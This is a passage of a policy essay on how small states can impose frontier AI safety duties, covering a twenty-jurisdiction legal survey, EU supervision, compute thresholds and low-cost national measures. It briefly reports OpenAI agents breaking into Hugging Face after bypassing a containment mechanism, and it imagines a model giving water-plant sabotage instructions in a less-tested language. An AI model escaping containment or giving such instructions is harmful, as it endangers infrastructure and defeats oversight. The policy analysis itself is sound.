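None of the conditions that American officials attach to AI chips requires anyone to test a model, and the other levers have not spread such a duty to smaller states either. One reason may be that very little frontier safety law exists.

### What twenty jurisdictions have written

Schwab and colleagues provide the best count of such law outside the United States and China. They mapped rules on general-purpose AI in the EU and nineteen individual jurisdictions, including France, Japan, the United Kingdom, Kenya, Nigeria and Peru. They chose the sample for regional spread and partly for the languages their team could read, and they warn against generalising from it.

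They looked for rules in four areas, which follow a danger from before a model's release to after an accident:

- Systemic risk assessment means that somebody has to consider whether a model could seriously harm a whole sector or society.
- Evaluation and verification means that somebody has to test a model or check a claim about it.
- Prohibitions and monitoring cover bans on certain uses or abilities, and any duty to watch for breaches.
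- Serious incident reporting means that somebody has to notify an authority after a grave harm, such as a death or major damage to infrastructure.

In June and July 2026 the researchers searched official gazettes, legal databases and ministry websites. They recorded each provision separately, noting whom it binds and whether it has legal force, and recorded an absence when a complete search of an area found nothing. This produced 587 records, made up of 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences. Anthropic's model Claude helped extract 471 of the records, and a researcher checked every one against the original text.

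Schwab and colleagues report that most of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas. They give the number as sixteen in their summary and fifteen in their conclusion. The difference seems to be Germany, which reaches three areas only if EU law is counted.

Only 85 of the provisions, or 22 percent, are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil have more than half of them. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, just six are binding, and 90 allow or require organisations to assess themselves.

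According to the summary, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but the detailed findings also list Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as binding on developers. That article only calls on companies to try to have high-impact AI certified in advance, which may be why it isn't in the summary. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills with real duties for developers, but none has passed.

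The other areas have similar gaps. The researchers found 127 prohibitions, of which 90 forbid a use of AI and only 24 forbid a capability. One concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capability. Outside the EU, no developer in the sample has a binding duty to report a serious incident.

Schwab and colleagues based the four areas in these counts partly on the AI Act, so the EU was likely to cover them best. They left out defence rules, court rulings and most voluntary company commitments. They also studied what the rules require, not what happens in practice. A Japanese expert told them that companies in Japan treat a ministry's guidance as an order. Some governments may therefore have more influence than their statutes suggest, but a sender looking for a binding duty to copy would still find hardly any outside the EU.

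### Who supervises the models

Copying the EU's own duty is harder than it looks, because the Commission, and not the national authorities, supervises the providers of general-purpose models.

The Commission's AI Office can evaluate models, demand documents, order a provider to fix a problem and impose fines, according to 高. In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

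A country outside the EU that copies only the parts of the Act enforced by national authorities gets a regulator for hiring software but not for frontier models. If it also copies the duties on model developers, no one is responsible for enforcing them. It could give the Commission's role to its own agency, as Serbia's draft might do, but the agency would need staff and bargaining power comparable to the Commission's, as well as the same legal powers.

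Staffing alone would be a problem for small states. The EU, with about 450 million people, has 36 staff in its model evaluation unit. At the same ratio, a country of three million would employ about a quarter of one evaluator, but a competent team has a minimum size regardless of the country's population.

The bargaining power would be even harder to copy. Suppose an agency in that country asks a developer in San Francisco for its unpublished test results, and the developer doesn't reply. Under the copied law, the agency could fine a developer with a turnover of $10 billion up to $300 million. If the developer earns $6 million a year in the country, that fine equals fifty years of local revenue, and the developer would probably leave the market rather than pay.

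A smaller state can instead rely on the Commission's work. Switzerland has hardly any rules of its own on general-purpose AI, and expert reviewers told Schwab and colleagues that it depends on the reach of EU rules. This protects Swiss users when a developer fixes the model itself, but not when the Commission orders the model off the EU market.

### Three tests for each lever

A lever can carry a frontier safety duty only if the sender has a binding duty that it can export, the recipient has someone to apply it to, and someone can check compliance.

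| Lever | Does the sender have a binding frontier duty to export? | Does the recipient have anyone to apply it to? | Can anyone check compliance? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU membership | Yes | Foreign developers that sell there, in practice only after accession | Yes, after accession, by the Commission |
| EU adequacy decision | No, because it concerns personal data | Many holders of personal data, but no frontier developer | Data practices only |
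| EU trade agreement | Yes, but the EU has not used one to export it | Foreign developers that sell there | Only if the EU shares what it knows |
| US trade agreement | No | Foreign developers that sell there, mostly American | Hardly, because the agreements restrict demands for proprietary information |
| Development finance | No, unless the EU is the lender | Public bodies and their suppliers | Yes for an agency's work, no for a model |
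| AI chips | No | Operators of data centres | Yes for chips, customers and reports, only partly for the quality of tests |

A sender could demand a duty that it doesn't impose at home. The United States already obtains digital promises from its trade partners that it doesn't make in return. But if it demanded frontier safety duties this way, Washington would be asking Kenya to regulate American developers more strictly than it does itself, which is hard to imagine.

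The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the closest thing the US government has to a frontier safety standard. Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) lists its four recommendations: strong internal controls on models, a dedicated team to run them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The accord refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, but *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala) notes that it creates no legally binding rules.

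The accord could still help other countries if the auditors' findings reached them. A trade partner might ask for a copy of each audit summary, which would take the developer little effort. But because the accord is voluntary, the companies can change the auditors' terms, and a partner government would have no right to complain if the summaries stopped. California's SB 53 is binding, but California can't sign trade agreements or license chip exports.

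**EU membership** does best in the table, although most smaller states can't join and it doesn't give a new member its own frontier regulator. If Montenegro joins, the Commission's authority over model developers will extend there on the day of accession. This will protect Montenegrins with little involvement from their own officials. Before accession, a candidate can write the duty into law but can't make developers obey it, and the EU can check only the candidate's statute and staff.

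**An adequacy decision** fails the first test because it depends only on data protection. A regulator can use data protection law to influence a developer, as Brazil's regulator did with Meta, but it can't use that law to ask the developer about weapons.

**Trade agreements** with the EU could carry frontier AI safety duties, because the EU has a binding duty and could offer better market access to a partner that adopted it. Its new agreement with Canada doesn't do this. A partner that accepted such a clause would also depend on the AI Office for evidence. The United States has no such duty to pass on through its agreements, and these can make it harder for a partner to impose its own, as the agreement with Malaysia shows.

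A lender that pays in instalments probably has the best available way to build a working office, but this doesn't help the office obtain anything from a developer abroad, because the developer has no stake in whether the government receives its next payment.

**Chips** could carry safety duties better than the table might suggest, because the duty could fall on a data centre's operator inside the recipient country. Officials could quickly confirm that the operator had collected a customer's safety plan. Judging the plan's quality would take experts, whom the United States could supply more easily than the recipient could, if it wanted to impose the duty at all.

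### A copied threshold misses some models

Even if a sender had a safety duty it could export, the recipient's law would still have to define which models it covers, usually by the number of operations used to train them.

These thresholds already conflict. A hypothetical model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations would be above the EU's threshold but below California's. It would also fall outside Korea's strictest category, which covers only state-of-the-art models that were trained with at least 10^26 operations and meet a test for the severity of their risks. A smaller state that copied Korea's decree would therefore cover fewer models than one that copied the AI Act, even though both laws seem to regulate the same technology.

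The higher threshold already fails to cover capable models, including most of those Anthropic released in 2026. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said the rules did not cover the Hugging Face break-in because they relied on this threshold alone.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) points out that Anthropic's compute figures include the later stages of training as well as the first. Regulators therefore could not bring these models above the threshold by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" still allows for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more compute. If they did, a threshold of 10^26 would cover those models but miss the ones just below them, which many more people may use.

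A lower threshold helps for a limited time. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of *g* each year, a model that needs *C* operations today will drop below a threshold *T* after

log(*C* / *T*) / log(*g*) years

If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 3 each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take fewer than 10^25 in about 2.1 years. If the factor were 6, it would take about 1.3 years to fall that far. Both rates are illustrative. A parliament that spends two years on a bill could pass a compute threshold that is already out of date, and most small parliaments will not amend it every year.

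Developers are discussing a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model can predict or compress text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed using it to set common limits that a developer would not cross until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responds to the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He thinks loss is useful but notes that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to do things like write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ in how dangerous they are. A regulator in a smaller state would also have to rely on the developer to report the figure accurately.

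A simpler option is for a smaller state's law to cover any model for which the developer already has to give a safety report to the EU or California. Developers would know which of their models were covered, and coverage would change whenever the EU or California changed its rules. However, the state would inherit any mistakes in the foreign definitions, and some constitutions restrict defining a law's scope by reference to foreign law.

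### Models that developers don't sell

Market access gives a government influence only over models that developers want to sell in its country. Developers increasingly have models that they use only internally.

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, that appear in charts Anthropic published that December. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released. A smaller state that had made safety tests a condition of sale would have had no right to ask about any of the three.

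A model that nobody sells can still harm people abroad. Deutscher reports that one of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the open internet. The target could as easily have been a hospital in a country where OpenAI had no customers. A foreign government has to rely on whatever the developer or its home regulator publishes about such a model.

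Outside evaluators might supply some of the missing evidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations in the company, with access similar to that of its own risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices and report incidents.

An earlier assessment shows how much such evaluators may have to leave out. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR reports that it could publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this evidence could help other developers move faster, which is itself a serious safety concern. METR did have the right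 to say when missing evidence mattered to a conclusion. A ministry abroad could therefore learn what METR thought and roughly how much evidence had been removed, but would have to trust METR's judgment.

### What a state of three million people could do

A smaller state can still act without waiting for Brussels or Washington. It can put duties on organisations inside its borders and on companies that want its government's money, and it can use those duties to learn about models it can't regulate directly.

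A hypothetical state of three million people has no date for joining the EU, and few people elsewhere speak its language. A foreign company runs a data centre there with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The government spends $4 million a year on AI services. Its central bank already supervises banks, and a small government team already handles cyber incidents. The state might adopt four measures.

| Measure | Who has to comply | What the state can do about a breach | Extra staff |
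| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports of serious AI incidents | Banks, hospitals, utilities and public bodies | Fine them or act through their existing regulators | 3 |
| Security rules and notice of large training runs | The data centre's operator | Suspend its operating licence | 1 |
| Safety evidence in public contracts | Companies that sell AI to the government | Withhold payment or change supplier | 2 |
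| Shared testing with other states | The state's own testers | Use the results in decisions on contracts | 2 |

At $60,000 each, the eight people would cost $480,000 a year. With another $120,000 for testing, the total would be $600,000, or 20 cents per resident. Finding the people may be harder than paying them because, according to Okolo and Raji, companies in richer countries draw AI specialists away with better salaries and resources.

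**Incident reporting** should probably come first, because it is useful even if nothing else works. Schwab and colleagues break a reporting duty into four parts: who receives the report, what triggers it, how soon it is due, and what happens if nobody sends it. Of the 27 reporting provisions they found, only three set both a deadline and a consequence for not reporting.

The imagined state could require organisations to report incidents to its cyber-incident team within 72 hours. Deciding which incidents they must report needs more care. If the state uses its existing rules on data breaches, a hospital whose AI system gives dangerous advice might have nothing to report, because nobody's data has leaked. India has partly addressed this problem by adding AI-assisted attacks to the events that organisations must report to its cyber-incident team within six hours. The state could likewise add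 cases in which an AI system causes serious harm or acts outside its permissions.

Fining organisations for failing to report incidents might discourage people from admitting mistakes. A committee of India's central bank has recommended leniency towards financial firms that report incidents promptly and in good faith, and the state could do the same by fining only organisations that hide an incident. It could also invite reports of near misses, which no government in the sample makes compulsory.

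**The data centre** is the state's only direct contact with the training of large models. At typical efficiency, 20,000 H100s could perform 10^25 operations in about fifteen days. An inspector who visited once a year would easily miss a training run of that size, so the operator should have to give notice before one starts, name the customer, and describe how it will protect the model from theft. The operator will usually have nothing to report, because such data centres mainly run models trained elsewhere.

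The operator risks losing customers to a neighbouring country with no such rule if the state asks for a long safety assessment or delays the work. A short notice and a security check are much less likely to drive customers away, particularly if serious customers want good security anyway.

**Public contracts** let the state ask for things it might struggle to require by law, and most of the American trade agreements do not prevent this. Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI offers a model. Ministries use check sheets to require testing, and they verify a system before release and again after a major update. The rules apply only to companies that sell to the government, but suppliers must respond to them to win a contract.

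The hypothetical state could require each supplier to identify the exact version of its model, summarize its safety tests, give notice of major updates and report serious incidents. It should accept reports already written for the EU or California, since a new format would add cost without adding information. A $4 million budget spread over several suppliers is too small to sway a frontier developer, but it will matter to the local companies that resell the developer's models. If five states with the same budget used identical terms, they would have a combined budget of $20 million, and a developer would need to prepare its answers only once.

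**Shared testing** would give the state evidence of its own. Two people can't evaluate a frontier model thoroughly, but they can check how it behaves in a language that its developer may hardly have tested. They could start from the testing tools and methods that Singapore publishes. If six states each contributed two people, all twelve could share one set of methods while each pair tested its own language. Kenya already belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which connects government testing bodies. Richer members of such groups may set the priorities, so the smaller ones should agree on some tests among themselves.

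The same group could keep a common database of incidents. Schwab and colleagues found no body in their sample responsible for combining reports about different models and different users. If three hospitals in three countries each report one strange failure, each regulator may treat its own case as an accident, while someone who sees all three reports can ask whether the same model was involved.

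Someone also has to be able to act on the test results. Eleven jurisdictions in the sample have created a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The imagined state could avoid this weakness without giving its testers new legal powers if each contract let the ministry suspend a model after a bad result. The central bank could expect the same of the banks it supervises. In the United Arab Emirates, the central bank's guidance tells banks to have outside experts review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year, and a bank that ignores the guidance could lose its licence.

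### A bad result after an update

Suppose a developer updates its model. The tax office uses the model to answer questions from the public, so the supplier has to announce the update and the two testers try it out. They find that the model refuses to explain how to disable a water plant's control system when asked in English, but gives clear instructions when asked in the national language.

The tax office suspends the service and asks the supplier to fix the fault. The cyber-incident team warns the water company, and the other five states repeat the test in their own languages. Two find the same fault, which suggests a general weakness in how the model handles less common languages.

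The group then sends its evidence to the developer and the AI Office. According to 高, any person or organisation can submit a complaint about a suspected breach that falls under the AI Office's sole authority. The AI Office isn't obliged to protect the imagined state, but the same weakness could affect people in the EU, and the Office can order the developer to act. The developer may well fix the fault before any order, because it is embarrassing, dangerous and probably cheap to correct.

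If the developer refuses and the AI Office does nothing, the state can do little more than cancel its contracts and publish the results. Its citizens could still reach the model over the internet, and the state would know nothing about the stronger version the developer was using internally. Even so, the water company would have had a warning, which it would not have got from a copied Article 55 with nobody to enforce it.

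Outside senders could make this cheaper and more effective. A lender could pay for the eight staff, and the EU could share what developers tell it about cyberattacks. The United States could make the notice of large training runs a condition of its chip licences, so that an operator couldn't avoid it by moving to a neighbouring country. Leicht's warning about wasted influence hardly applies to these measures.
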